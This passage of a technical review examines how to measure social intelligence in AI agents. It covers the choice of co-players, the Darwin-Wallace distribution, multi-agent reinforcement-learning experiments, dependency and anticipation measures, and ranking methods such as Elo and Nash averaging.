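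With only 20 people, the comparison is rough, but the reported statistics make it unlikely that people had a true lead of more than about 0.05. The program did have some help, because the researchers had tried 400 combinations of its settings, with 1,000 practice sessions for each, while the people got only instructions.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspected that people and Q-learning scored similarly because the environments' simple repeating patterns left no room for rich interaction, not because the two are equally intelligent. They recommended giving more weight to social ability and to building on earlier knowledge. A test of social ability needs other agents, so its designers have to decide which ones to include.

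### The circularity problem

The presence of other agents isn't enough to make a test social. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, which reports the follow-up experiments, points out that doing well among bacteria or sea sponges isn't what we mean by social intelligence. How socially demanding a test is depends on how socially intelligent its co-players are. But measuring their social intelligence also requires a test with co-players, so the problem is circular.

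Chess avoids this problem by using relative ratings. Elo ratings predict who will beat whom, but they could stay the same if every player became equally worse overnight. Similarly, a tester who picks arbitrary co-players can rank two agents that both face them, but can't tell how much social intelligence either has.

For some purposes a ranking is enough. A company choosing between two negotiating programs needs to know which does better with its own customers, and it doesn't have to measure the customers' social intelligence first. The circularity matters if we want one scale for people, apes and programs, or want to compare agents that were tested with different co-players.

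### The Darwin-Wallace distribution

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, proposed replacing the circle with a series of generations. Their Darwin-Wallace distribution, named after the two naturalists who proposed natural selection, gives a weight to every combination of an environment and a group of agents. It works roughly like this:

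1. In generation 0, every environment and every agent gets a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest program, as in universal intelligence. Simple agents therefore have most of the weight.
2. Several agents, drawn at random using these weights, share an environment and collect rewards for a while.
3. Each agent then "dies" with a probability that depends on its average reward R:

   d(R) = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε

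The constant δ sets how much reward matters, and ε is the risk that even the best agent faces.
4. A new agent, drawn using the previous generation's weights, replaces each agent that died.
5. With a fixed probability, a new environment replaces the old one while the agents stay. This favours agents that can adapt over agents that happen to suit one environment.
6. The resulting mix of agents sets the weights for the next generation, and the process repeats from step 2.

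For example, let δ be 0.5 and ε be 0.1. An agent that averages a reward of 1 then dies with probability 0.10, and an agent that averages 0 dies with probability 0.35. Suppose that 10% of the agents are learners that always average 1, and that the rest are dull and average 0. In each generation some learners survive, and some of the replacements are learners too. After one generation their share is:

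0.10 × 0.90 + 0.325 × 0.10 = 0.1225

Here 0.325 is the share of all agents that died. After ten generations, 54% of the agents are learners. (The 2011 paper also allows a version in which replacements always come from generation 0. In that version, the learners' share would never pass 28%.)

For each generation, social intelligence is defined as an agent's expected performance with environments and co-players drawn using that generation's weights. Later generations should require more social skill, because an agent has to do well among co-players that have already done well among others.

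Nobody can calculate these weights exactly, because they depend on K. Computable substitutes exist, but the process would still be impractically slow. Suppose a socially skilled agent needs a program 200 bits longer than a dull one, and so starts with 2^(−200) of its weight. If that ratio grew by 25% per generation, the skilled agent's weight would in theory catch up in about 620 generations. But a real simulation has a limited number of agents and would almost certainly never draw the skilled one. Biological evolution can build complicated animals through small changes to simpler ones, but the Darwin-Wallace process has no inheritance or mutation.

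Later generations might also fail to be more demanding. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, defectors always earn more in a population of unconditional cooperators and defectors, so they take over. Once everybody defects, a tester can't distinguish another defector from a tit-for-tat player, because both earn −1/3. Changing the environment makes this less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

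Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore suggest an approximation. A tester starts with a set of agents, such as existing AI algorithms, and lets them interact in varied environments. The tester keeps most of those that score well, drops most of the others, adds some new ones, and uses the survivors as co-players at the next level. A very intelligent agent may do badly at a low level, much as a guess of 0 loses among beginners in the guessing game, so the tester should let such agents try again at a higher level.

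This is practical, but the levels are still relative. An agent that has passed level 5 has done well among agents that passed level 4, and so on down to whatever the tester started with. Two testers who start with different algorithms could end up with different scales.

### Six agents in nine cells

To build such a scale, researchers first need to know what co-players do to scores. The 2012 experiments used 100 randomly generated spaces of nine cells and up to six agents:

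- The random agent picks any available move.
- The follower moves to Good's cell if that cell is next to it, and otherwise moves at random while trying to avoid Evil.
- The oracle knows where Good will go next and moves there if it can.
- Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning are three similar learning programs.

In the competitive runs, agents in the same cell split the reward there. In the cooperative runs, all the agents pooled their rewards and each received the average.

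| Agents present | Rewards | Steps | Scores of the learning programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Own | 10,000 | Approaching 0.5 |
| All six | Split | 10,000 | About the same as the random agent |
| Three learning programs and the random agent | Split | 10,000 | Below 0.02 |
| Three learning programs | Split | 100,000 | About 0.1 to 0.2 |
| All six | Pooled | 10,000 | No sign of better learning than when competing |
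| Three learning programs and the random agent | Pooled | 10,000 | Worse than when competing |
| Three learning programs | Pooled | 100,000 | Slightly better on average than when competing |

When all six competed, the oracle still did well, though worse than it had alone, and the follower collected almost everything the oracle lost. The learning programs' performance collapsed, and removing the oracle and the follower barely helped. The strength of the co-players hardly mattered to the learning programs, but their number did, because each co-player enlarged the programs' tables.

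The follower ignores everyone except Good and Evil, so it has no social ability, yet it performed far better with five co-players than the programs that kept track of everyone.

*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Even unintelligent co-players lower scores sharply, so a single generation of the Darwin-Wallace process might make a big difference, and testers could perhaps measure social intelligence using co-players less intelligent than the evaluated agent. However, co-players can make a test harder without making it more social.

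Pooling made learning harder when the random agent was present, because each agent's reward then depended partly on moves it hadn't made. Without the random agent, SARSA gained most from pooling and QV-learning least. When a team of two Q-learning agents played a team of two SARSA agents, neither team was clearly better, but in each team one member usually scored about 0.13 and the other close to 0. The researchers couldn't tell what role the weaker member played.

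Co-players also shifted the zero point of the scale. A random agent averages 0 alone but less than 0 in competition, because the others take the good rewards and leave the bad ones. The size of the drop depends on who the others are, so a score of 0.1 no longer has a fixed meaning.

The researchers guessed that people would do much better than the learning programs on the test with a few other agents present. In 2016 Insa Cabrera was still recommending that experiment, and expected people to do better mostly because they handle noise better. If that were the reason, the test would distinguish people from Q-learning without measuring anything social.

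### Rankings that change with the co-players

The 2016 experiments used a random agent and the four Q-learning agents from the previous section (selfish, communal, merciful and harmful). Insa Cabrera filled the line-ups with these five agents and trained the members of each line-up together before scoring them.

The first of the three environments was a three-player prisoner's dilemma. A player who stays silent earns 7, 3 or 0, depending on whether none, one or both of the others betray, and a player who betrays earns 9, 5 or 1 in the same cases. The second environment was a Good and Evil space with six cells. The third was predator-prey, in which three predators start in three corners of a space and try to catch a prey that starts in the fourth.

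| Agent | Dilemma, one team | Dilemma, two against one | Dilemma, no teams | Good and Evil, average | Predator-prey, as predator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.30 | 3.42 | 2.11 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Selfish | 4.02 | 3.52 | 2.99 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Communal | 5.16 | 3.86 | 3.03 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Merciful | 5.21 | 3.96 | 3.04 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Harmful | 4.05 | 3.42 | 2.95 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The merciful agent came first in the dilemma but last of the four learners in the Good and Evil space. The number of agents again had a large effect in that space. The selfish agent scored 0.88 alone, 0.52 with one rival and 0.29 with two, partly because rivals share the rewards.

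The predator-prey scores in the table are averages over many line-ups. Insa Cabrera also tracked predators during training with particular teammates and prey. Each predator earns 6 if the team catches the prey by the end of a six-step episode, and −6 if it doesn't. A score of s therefore means that the team caught the prey in a fraction (1 + s)/2 of the episodes.

| Prey | Two teammates | Learning agent as third predator | Random agent as third predator |
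|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | About −0.06 (47% caught) | About −0.15 (43%) |
| Learning | Random | Up to about 0.08 (54%) | About 0.10 (55%) |
| Random | Learning | Clearly better than with random teammates | Also better |
| Learning | Learning | Slightly better than with random teammates | Worse than the learning agents |

With random teammates and a learning prey, the random agent was the best predator. Insa Cabrera attributes this to purposeful predators being easier for the prey to anticipate and dodge. With learning teammates, the random agent fell behind the others. The ranking therefore depended on the co-players, even though the game stayed the same. However, the random agent's lead was only about one extra catch per hundred episodes.

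Insa Cabrera concludes that social behaviour helps an agent only when other social agents are present. The first row of the table doesn't fit this conclusion, because the learning agents there beat the random agent even though all the other agents were random.

The learning prey was also easier to catch than the random prey. Even three random predators, which predict nothing, caught the learning prey in 55% of episodes and the random prey in 43%, so the learning prey must have picked up habits that made it easier to catch. Insa Cabrera suggests that a prey with a simple strategy is easier to predict, but that can't explain the random predators' results. Testers therefore can't assume that a learning opponent makes a harder test than a random one. They need to check how hard each co-player is to play against, even when they know how it works.

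### Letting the test copy the evaluated agent

A scale built from existing algorithms can't go much higher than the best of them. Alexander, in *Extended subdomains*, makes a similar objection to the 2011 proposal. Almost no co-players generated at random will be intelligent, and a tester who could generate intelligent ones would have nearly solved the problem of building artificial general intelligence. The same problem affects any collection of simple tests. The characters in an Atari game follow short scripts, and replacing one with an intelligent agent would make the test far more complicated than the game.

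This objection is weaker now that testers can use language models as co-players, as Weidmann and colleagues did with their AI followers. But it still applies when the agent being tested is more capable than any co-player the tester can find.

Alexander solves this by letting the environment run copies of the evaluated agent. Suppose a game takes 1,000 bits to describe and a good partner takes 1,000,000. The game with that partner takes about 1,001,000 bits, but "play this game with a copy of yourself" takes little more than 1,000. Alexander proves more generally that one test that can copy the evaluated agent replaces a family of tests, each built around a different agent.

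In a version of rock, paper, scissors, for example, the environment creates a fresh copy of the agent as its opponent. After every round, the copy receives the opposite of the agent's reward and trains on the result twice, while the agent trains on it once. The environment needs only 10 or 20 lines of code.

Alexander argues that playing against a copy of yourself can be social, because an agent's behaviour depends on its training as well as its code, so a copy with a different history can behave quite differently. For example, a chess program could face a copy that has had 50 years of random experience. This is reasonable, but the copy still learns in the same way and may have the same blind spots. Two copies might therefore coordinate easily with each other but fail with anyone else.

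Testing an agent with copies of itself removes one source of bias. A fixed co-player built from a neural network might favour evaluated agents of the same type. Alexander compares this to judging a Martian by how well it raises a human baby, when it would be fairer to see how well it raises a Martian baby.

Testing an agent with copies of itself requires its source code, or something equivalent, and enough computing power to run the copies. This is practically impossible with people, since even a genetic clone would lack the original's lifetime of experience. Testers therefore can't use this method to measure people and machines on the same scale.

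Another drawback is that every agent gets a different test. In the rock, paper, scissors example, an agent that always moves at random breaks even on average. A good learner may lose to a copy of itself that has trained twice as much, and so score lower than the random agent. The method also doesn't guarantee that the test is social. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues use environments of this kind to study self-reflection, and Alexander doesn't yet know how to narrow them down to social ones.

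### All agents, a fixed set or an adaptive one

A tester can include all possible agents, choose a fixed set that represents some group, or change the co-players to suit the evaluated agent. The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section shows how much this choice matters. To illustrate the first option with a small example, suppose only the cooperator, the defector and tit-for-tat exist, and tit-for-tat's program is three bits longer than each of the others. Tit-for-tat then has an eighth of the weight of each of the other two agents.

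| Population | Cooperator scores | Defector scores | Tit-for-tat scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, weighted by simplicity | −0.29 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Fixed set with equal weights | −0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| A copy of the evaluated agent | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.33 |

The defector goes from first place to last, and the cooperator from last to joint first.

Including all possible agents, weighted by simplicity, seems the least arbitrary choice, though the weights still depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity. The bigger problem is that simple agents dominate, so the test mostly measures how well an agent exploits or tolerates uninteresting ones. The Darwin-Wallace distribution is meant to avoid this problem while keeping the generality, but nobody can calculate it.

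A fixed set of other agents is much easier to use, and every evaluated agent faces the same test. The tester has to say whom the set represents. I think this is an advantage, because "does well with British teenagers" is a clearer claim than "is socially intelligent". However, a fixed set may be too weak or too strong for some agents.

An adaptive set solves that problem by matching each agent with co-players near its own level. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues note in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* that good sports tournaments are largely designed to yield as much information as possible. Under the usual model behind Elo ratings, a match that a player has a 50% chance of winning gives about five times as much information about the player's strength as one with a 95% chance. But to compare agents that met different opponents, the tester has to assume that a single number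 describes each agent's strength. The predator-prey results cast doubt on this assumption, because the random agent did better than the learning agents in one line-up and worse in another.

The best compromise is probably to fix the set of co-players and their weights, but let the results so far determine how many games the evaluated agent plays against each one. The agent should play at least a few games against every co-player, so that the tester doesn't have to guess any of the results. The tester can then run more games against the co-players whose results are still uncertain, and report scores separately for each kind of co-player.

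Another weakness of a fixed set of co-players is that developers can tune an agent to it. Insa Cabrera recommends that the evaluated agent not know its co-players in advance, and some current contests follow the same principle by keeping their co-players out of training.

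## When an environment requires social behaviour

Even with well-chosen co-players, a test isn't social if the environment gives the evaluated agent no reason to deal with them. In *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2015) look for tests in which an agent has to understand or influence the others to reach its goals, and in which general intelligence alone isn't enough. A test is also slow when agents hardly affect one another, because most steps give no information about social ability.

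### Two separate mazes

Suppose two agents each try to get out of identical but separate mazes, and neither can see the other. An agent earns 1 for finding the exit and −1 for failing. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo point out that a tester can make this look like a two-player game just by changing the rewards. The tester can set the agents against each other by giving each one half the difference between its own result and the other's, or pool the rewards and give both agents the average.

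| Who gets out | Separate rewards | Set against each other | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Only the first agent | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |
| Only the second agent | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Neither | −1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | −1 and −1 |

Each agent is solving a maze alone, and the best it can do is find the exit, however the tester assigns rewards. But if all four outcomes are equally likely, the correlation between the two agents' rewards is 0 when the rewards are separate, −1 when the tester sets them against each other, and 1 when the tester pools them. Somebody who saw only the rewards might mistake the agents for rivals in the second case and partners in the third.

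Similar behaviour isn't good evidence of interaction either. Both agents may turn left at the same moment because their mazes are the same.

Tests of language-model teams have the same problem. Researchers often give a team a benchmark designed for one model and report a higher score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) warns that any system with enough computing power can improve its score, so the improvement doesn't show that the models coordinated. According to *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026), running one strong model several times achieves much of the gain from coordination, and a team with the same budget can do worse than that model. Giving the models different roles doesn't guarantee that they interact. *TeamBench* (2026) notes that if the roles exist only in the prompts, one dominant model can take over all of them.

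### Action dependency

Since correlation isn't enough, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo change the co-players and look at what happens to the evaluated agent. Action dependency is how much the agent's actions change:

AD(π) = Σ w(u) · w(v) · Δ(A(π, u), A(π, v)) ÷ Σ w(u) · w(v)

Here π is the evaluated agent, and both sums run over all pairs of different co-player line-ups, u and v, with weights w(u) and w(v). A(π, u) gives the probability of each sequence of actions π might perform with u. The formula compares these probabilities because an agent that chose its actions by tossing a coin would otherwise seem to respond to its co-players.

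The function Δ measures the difference. In the simplest version, it returns 1 if the two results differ and 0 if they are the same, so AD is the weighted share of pairs that lead to different behaviour. (The text of the 2014 paper states this the wrong way round, but its calculations use 1 for a difference.)

The three agents from the earlier prisoner's dilemma show how this works. Always-defect does the same thing with everyone, so its action dependency is 0, and so is that of always-cooperate. Tit-for-tat cooperates throughout with always-cooperate and with a copy of itself, but from the second round on it defects against always-defect. With equal weights, its action dependency is:

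(1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2/3

The three numbers in brackets compare always-cooperate with always-defect, always-cooperate with tit-for-tat, and always-defect with tit-for-tat.

A yes-or-no difference function can exaggerate how much agents interact. Suppose an agent copies its co-player's first move and then cooperates for the next thousand rounds. If the co-player's first move changes, only one of the agent's moves changes, but the function counts the whole sequence as different. Comparing how often the agent uses each action would avoid this, but would miss changes in the order of actions. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo suggest comparing short runs of actions as another option.

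Action dependency is meant to rule out cases like the mazes, where the agents don't influence each other's actions. It does this for an agent with a fixed plan, but not always for one that learns. If the tester pools the rewards, a learner that found the exit may still get 0 because its partner failed, and so may try a different route next time. With a better partner, it would have received 1 and kept to the same route. Its actions therefore depend on the partner, even though it doesn't know the partner exists. A tester could check for this by withholding the rewards during the test.

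### Reward dependency

Agents can also respond to one another when nothing is at stake. For example, somebody might wave back at a neighbour while solving a maze. Ecologists use the term neutralism for two species that live together without affecting each other. Reward dependency is a check for the equivalent in a test, and it replaces the actions in the previous formula with average rewards:

RD(π) = Σ w(u) · w(v) · Δ(R(π, u), R(π, v)) ÷ Σ w(u) · w(v)

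Always-defect earns 1 against always-cooperate and −1/3 against each of the other two. Two of the three pairs of rewards differ, so its reward dependency is 2/3. Tit-for-tat and always-cooperate also get 2/3.

| | Rewards stay the same | Rewards change |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions stay the same** | Separate mazes with separate rewards | Always-defect |
| **Actions change** | Waving at a neighbour | Tit-for-tat |

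A tester who measured only reward dependency couldn't tell always-defect from tit-for-tat, and one who measured only action dependency might mistake waving for a useful response.

High values of both still don't show that an agent responds well. For example, a contrarian cooperates in the first round and then always does the opposite of its co-player's last move. It exploits always-cooperate and lets always-defect exploit it. Against tit-for-tat, it repeats a four-round cycle.

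| Evaluated agent | Action dependency | Reward dependency | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 0 | 2/3 | −1/9 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 2/3 | 1/9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/9 |
| Contrarian | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The contrarian has the highest possible value on both measures but earns less than tit-for-tat or always-defect. Liu and colleagues' check on simulated footballers had the same limitation.

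Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo average these values over the evaluated agents and the slots to describe a whole testbed. If the evaluated agents are always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat, the dilemma has a reward dependency of 2/3 but an action dependency of 2/9. Both would be 2/3 if tit-for-tat were the only evaluated agent. A low action dependency can therefore mean either that the environment gives agents no chance to respond or that the evaluated agents don't take it.

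*CoCoBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents doing household tasks, uses a condition that depends more on the task. A task is "coordination-coupled" if one agent's action changes whether another agent's action is valid, useful or efficient. The pooled mazes fail this condition, although their reward dependency can reach 1. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma arguably fails it too, because defecting gains a player 2/3 whatever the other player does. Repeating the game creates the coupling only if some players respond to earlier rounds.

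### Competition or cooperation

Reward dependency doesn't show whether the agents help or harm one another. For this, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo calculate the correlation between the rewards in two slots, *i* and *j*, as the co-players change:

SRD(π) = correlation of R_i and R_j over all line-ups with π in slot *i*

A value of −1 means the slots are fully competitive, and 1 means they are fully cooperative. Two slots in the same team always have a correlation of 1, since their rewards are identical. In a zero-sum game between two teams, slots in opposing teams have a correlation of −1, unless every match is a tie.

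The prisoner's dilemma has no such fixed value. When always-defect meets always-cooperate, it earns 1 and its co-player earns −1. In its other two matches, both players earn −1/3. Always-defect therefore does better when its co-player does worse, and its correlation is −1. The same is true of always-cooperate. Tit-for-tat earns exactly what its co-player earns in every match, so its correlation is 1. The average for the three agents is −1/3, which would suggest a mildly competitive game, even though each agent's own correlation is either −1 or 1.

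These extreme values are also partly due to the small number of co-players. Each agent's matches produce only two different pairs of rewards, and a correlation calculated from two points is always −1 or 1 if both rewards differ between them. With only one line-up, the correlation is undefined. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo nevertheless assign −1 or 1 to single line-ups when they prove that the dilemma can reach both extremes. Their conclusion is still correct, as always-defect and tit-for-tat show.

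Agents can affect one another even when the correlation between their rewards is 0. For example, if an agent earns −1, 0 and 1 against three co-players that earn 1, −1 and 1, the correlation is 0, although the agent's reward is different with each co-player. The tester should therefore check for reward dependency first and then use the correlation to find the direction of that dependency. As the mazes showed, even a correlation of −1 or 1 is not evidence of social behaviour.

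### The anticipation benefits

None of these measures shows whether it pays to predict what others will do. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call this idea very elusive and offer two approximations, both of which use a random agent for comparison. The first is the competitive anticipation benefit, for players in different teams:

AComp(π, v) = ½ · [R(π, v) − R(π, random)]

If the evaluated agent π earns more against co-player v than against a random agent, the benefit is positive. The idea is that nobody can predict a random agent, so an agent that predicts well should do better against one with regular habits. A predator, for example, may catch a prey more easily once it has learned the prey's usual escape route. For each evaluated agent, the tester uses the co-player that gives the highest benefit. (In games with more players, the tester also averages over the agents in the remaining slots.)

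The cooperative anticipation benefit compares how two teammates do together with how each does alongside a random agent:

ACoop(π, v) = ¼ · [R₁(π, v) + R₂(π, v) − R₁(π, random) − R₂(random, v)]

R₁ and R₂ are the rewards in the first and second slots, and the factors ½ and ¼ keep the results between −1 and 1. This benefit isn't defined for the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where each player is a separate team. The last column of the table therefore uses the one-team version, in which both players receive the average of their rewards.

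| Evaluated agent | Reward against random agent | Best reward against the three co-players | Competitive benefit | Cooperative benefit, as one team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| Always-defect | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Always-defect and always-cooperate both have twice the competitive benefit of tit-for-tat, but neither predicts anything. They do better with always-cooperate than with a random agent because always-cooperate cooperates in every round, while the random agent cooperates in only half. The measure can't separate the advantage of a predictable co-player from that of a generous one.

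An agent can even raise its competitive benefit by playing worse. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo obtain the highest benefit possible in this game, 2/3, with an agent that defects until its co-player defects and then cooperates forever. Against always-cooperate it earns 1, the same as always-defect. Against a random agent, which soon defects, it switches to cooperating and averages −1/3, whereas always-defect would average 1/3. Its benefit is twice that of always-defect only because it does worse against the random agent.

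The cooperative benefit gives a more sensible ranking of these three agents, but it fails on the mazes. Suppose that two agents always find the exit and a random agent never does. With pooled rewards, the two good agents earn 1 each, and either of them earns 0 with a random partner. The cooperative benefit is then:

¼ × (1 + 1 − 0 − 0) = ½

So the measure shows a large benefit from anticipation for two agents that can't see each other. The reason is that replacing a good partner with a random one removes the partner's own contribution as well as any coordination. A tester could correct for this by also including a team of two random agents, which earns −1 here, and counting each team's reward once:

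1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0

This leaves only what the two agents achieve beyond the sum of their separate contributions. In the one-team dilemma, the corrected value is 0 for two unconditional cooperators and 1/3 for two tit-for-tat players, where each player's cooperation depends on the other's.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge a further difficulty with teams of three or more. If a task needs everyone to coordinate, a single member acting randomly may ruin it, so comparing two members at a time can miss the benefit of coordination. They suggest extending the formula to the whole team.

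### A measure of testbeds or of agents?

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo use the anticipation benefit to describe a testbed together with a class of evaluated agents, so they could reply that it was never meant to score one agent's skill. Taking the best co-player makes sense if the question is whether the testbed offers anything to exploit. On this view, the fact that always-defect beats tit-for-tat is no more of a problem than the contrarian's high action dependency.

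This reply explains why an individual value is not a ranking, but the measure has the same fault when it describes a testbed. The dilemma's competitive benefit is 1/3 if the evaluated agents are always-cooperate and always-defect, and 1/6 if tit-for-tat is the only evaluated agent. The game thus appears to reward anticipation more when the agents playing it cannot anticipate. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also take the highest value to mean that every evaluated agent "perfectly anticipates" its competitors, which is a claim about the agents' ability.

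The benefit measure can also miss useful responses. Against always-defect, tit-for-tat stops cooperating after one round, so it earns −1/3 in the long run instead of the −1 it would earn by continuing to cooperate. Its benefit against that co-player is still −1/6, because any sensible player would do worse against a constant defector than against a random agent.

A closer control would be a co-player that uses each action as often as the original does, but in random order. Suppose a co-player in rock, paper, scissors repeats those three moves in that order. An agent that has learned the cycle wins every round, but would break even if the same moves came in random order. The difference must come from predicting the order. An agent that always plays paper breaks even in both cases, so it gets no credit for prediction. An agent that always defects against a co-player that always cooperates gets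 no credit either, because reordering identical moves changes nothing.

This control can mislead because the reordered co-player no longer reacts to anything. An agent might cooperate with tit-for-tat because it expects retaliation, and defect against the reordered version because that version never retaliates. It would earn 1/3 with the original and 1 with the control, so its understanding of tit-for-tat would count against it. The control works for testing whether an agent can predict fixed habits, but not for testing how agents influence one another.

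### What the measures leave out

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo say their properties may not cover communication between teammates, misleading opponents, or influencing other agents' actions for one's own benefit. Action dependency, for example, measures whether the evaluated agent changes its behaviour, but not whether it gets others to change theirs. A poker player who bluffs well may follow the same plan against everyone and so have low action dependency, even though the bluff works only because of what the opponents believe.

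Agents can communicate through their ordinary moves, but this is difficult. Requiring a particular language would exclude any agent that can't use it. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo suggest adding a few actions with no fixed meaning, which agents could use as simple signals. Some or all of the other agents would be able to see these actions immediately.

The properties also don't show how much each agent contributes to its team, or how its presence affects the other teams. When teammates receive equal rewards, an agent that contributes nothing earns as much as the teammate that did the work. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a team's reward by contribution. It is the average amount that a member adds over every order in which the team could have come together. Suppose Ana earns 6 alone, Ben earns 0 alone, and together they earn 10. Ana adds 6 if she comes first and 10 if she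 comes second, so her share is 8. Ben adds 0 or 4, so his share is 2. Equal rewards would give them 5 each. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo chose equal rewards for simplicity, so their rewards don't measure individual contributions. Weidmann and Deming tackled that problem by moving people between teams.

*Coordination Matters* (2026) directly measures how agents that learn to cooperate divide useful work, how often they choose the same task or get in one another's way, and how much time they waste. These measures could reveal an agent that contributes little to the team, which a shared reward doesn't show. However, they have to be adapted to each environment, and the paper doesn't propose combining them into a universal score.

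## Five games assessed as tests of social intelligence

A game in which players respond to one another can still be a poor test, for example if everybody gets the same score. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore add several properties that concern measurement and use the full list to assess five games: matching pennies, the prisoner's dilemma, a predator-prey chase, Pac-Man and robot soccer. They conclude that none is a valid test of social intelligence.

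### Telling agents apart

A test discriminates if different agents get different results. Fine discrimination is the share of cases in which two evaluated agents earn different rewards with the same co-players. Coarse discrimination is the share of pairs of agents whose overall scores differ. The three agents from the earlier prisoner's dilemma show why a tester might want both measures.

| Pair of evaluated agents | Co-players with whom their rewards differ | Overall scores |
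|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate and always-defect | 3 of 3 | Different |
| Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat | 1 of 3 | Different |
| Always-defect and tit-for-tat | 2 of 3 | Same |

Always-defect earns more than tit-for-tat against always-cooperate and less against tit-for-tat. The two differences cancel out, so somebody who saw only the overall scores would think the agents were equally good with everyone. (In a test with any randomness, hardly any two results are exactly equal, so the tester should count only differences larger than the margin of error.)

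A test can also distinguish agents without ranking them. To check for a ranking, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo take three evaluated agents at a time and have each pair play each other. Strict grading is the share of trios that a tester can rank so that each agent earns less than every agent above it. Partial grading also accepts ties.

Tit-for-tat ties with both always-cooperate and always-defect in the long run, so these three strategies get 0 for strict grading and 1 for partial grading. In rock-paper-scissors, always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors get 0 for both. If every match in a game ended in a tie, partial grading would be 1 even though the results would not distinguish the players, so a high value for partial grading means little without good discrimination.

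Partial grading also accepts some odd orderings. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo mention soccer leagues in which two teams keep drawing, while a third regularly beats one and loses to the other. Partial grading counts the three teams as ordered, even though the third ranks between two teams that appear equal.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

The rock, paper and scissors players form a cycle, also called a non-transitive result. Any ranking of them is misleading because it puts one player above another who beats them.

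Short tournaments can produce cycles by luck. If three equally good players play one game per pair and nobody draws, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time. But some cycles are real. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) discusses one among three Go programs: Zen, a version of AlphaGo using a value network, and another using a policy network.

| Match | First program's actual win rate | Elo prediction | Multidimensional Elo prediction |
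|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The Elo model treats odds as multiplying, so if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. Ratings that favour A over B and B over C therefore can't also favour C over A.

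Balduzzi and colleagues propose multidimensional Elo, which gives each player a rating and a position on a plane. A player gets a bonus against opponents less than half a turn ahead of it around the centre, and a penalty against those less than half a turn behind. Rock, paper and scissors would have equal ratings and sit a third of a turn apart. The method improves the predictions but still doesn't identify the best player.

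Their other method, Nash averaging, does produce a score for each agent:

1. Imagine two managers who each choose a mix of agents, and each want their mix to beat the other's.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium, which here is a mix that no other mix beats on average. If there are several, take the most even one.
3. Score each agent by its average result against that mix.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. The equilibrium mix contains a third of each, and all three agents score 0. If someone adds a second copy of C, a plain average of the log-odds gives A −1.15 and B 1.15, only because C now counts twice. Nash averaging splits C's share between the two copies, so every score stays at 0.

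Testers could therefore include many similar co-players without distorting the result, but they would lose control over which co-players matter. If one agent beats all the others, the mix contains only that agent, and the others are scored only on how they do against it. A negotiator would then get no credit for doing well with ordinary customers. Balduzzi and colleagues add that a small change in the results can change the equilibrium sharply.

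Nash averaging was also designed for two-player zero-sum games, which leaves out much of social life. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that versions for other games may lose the protection against copies. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, the one who swerves gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −12. The most even equilibrium rates swerving and going straight equally, at −1/12. Adding a second copy of "go straight" makes the method select a different equilibrium, in which one driver swerves and, for that driver, swerving is rated −1 and going straight −12. The paper proposes another way to select the equilibrium that avoids this problem.

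Other methods don't use a Nash equilibrium. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AlphaRank, which simulates evolution and scores each agent by its long-run share of the population. If three agents beat one another in an even cycle, each scores a third. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) uses voting methods. In the Atari example that *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes, each of 57 games counts as a voter and ranks the agents by average score.

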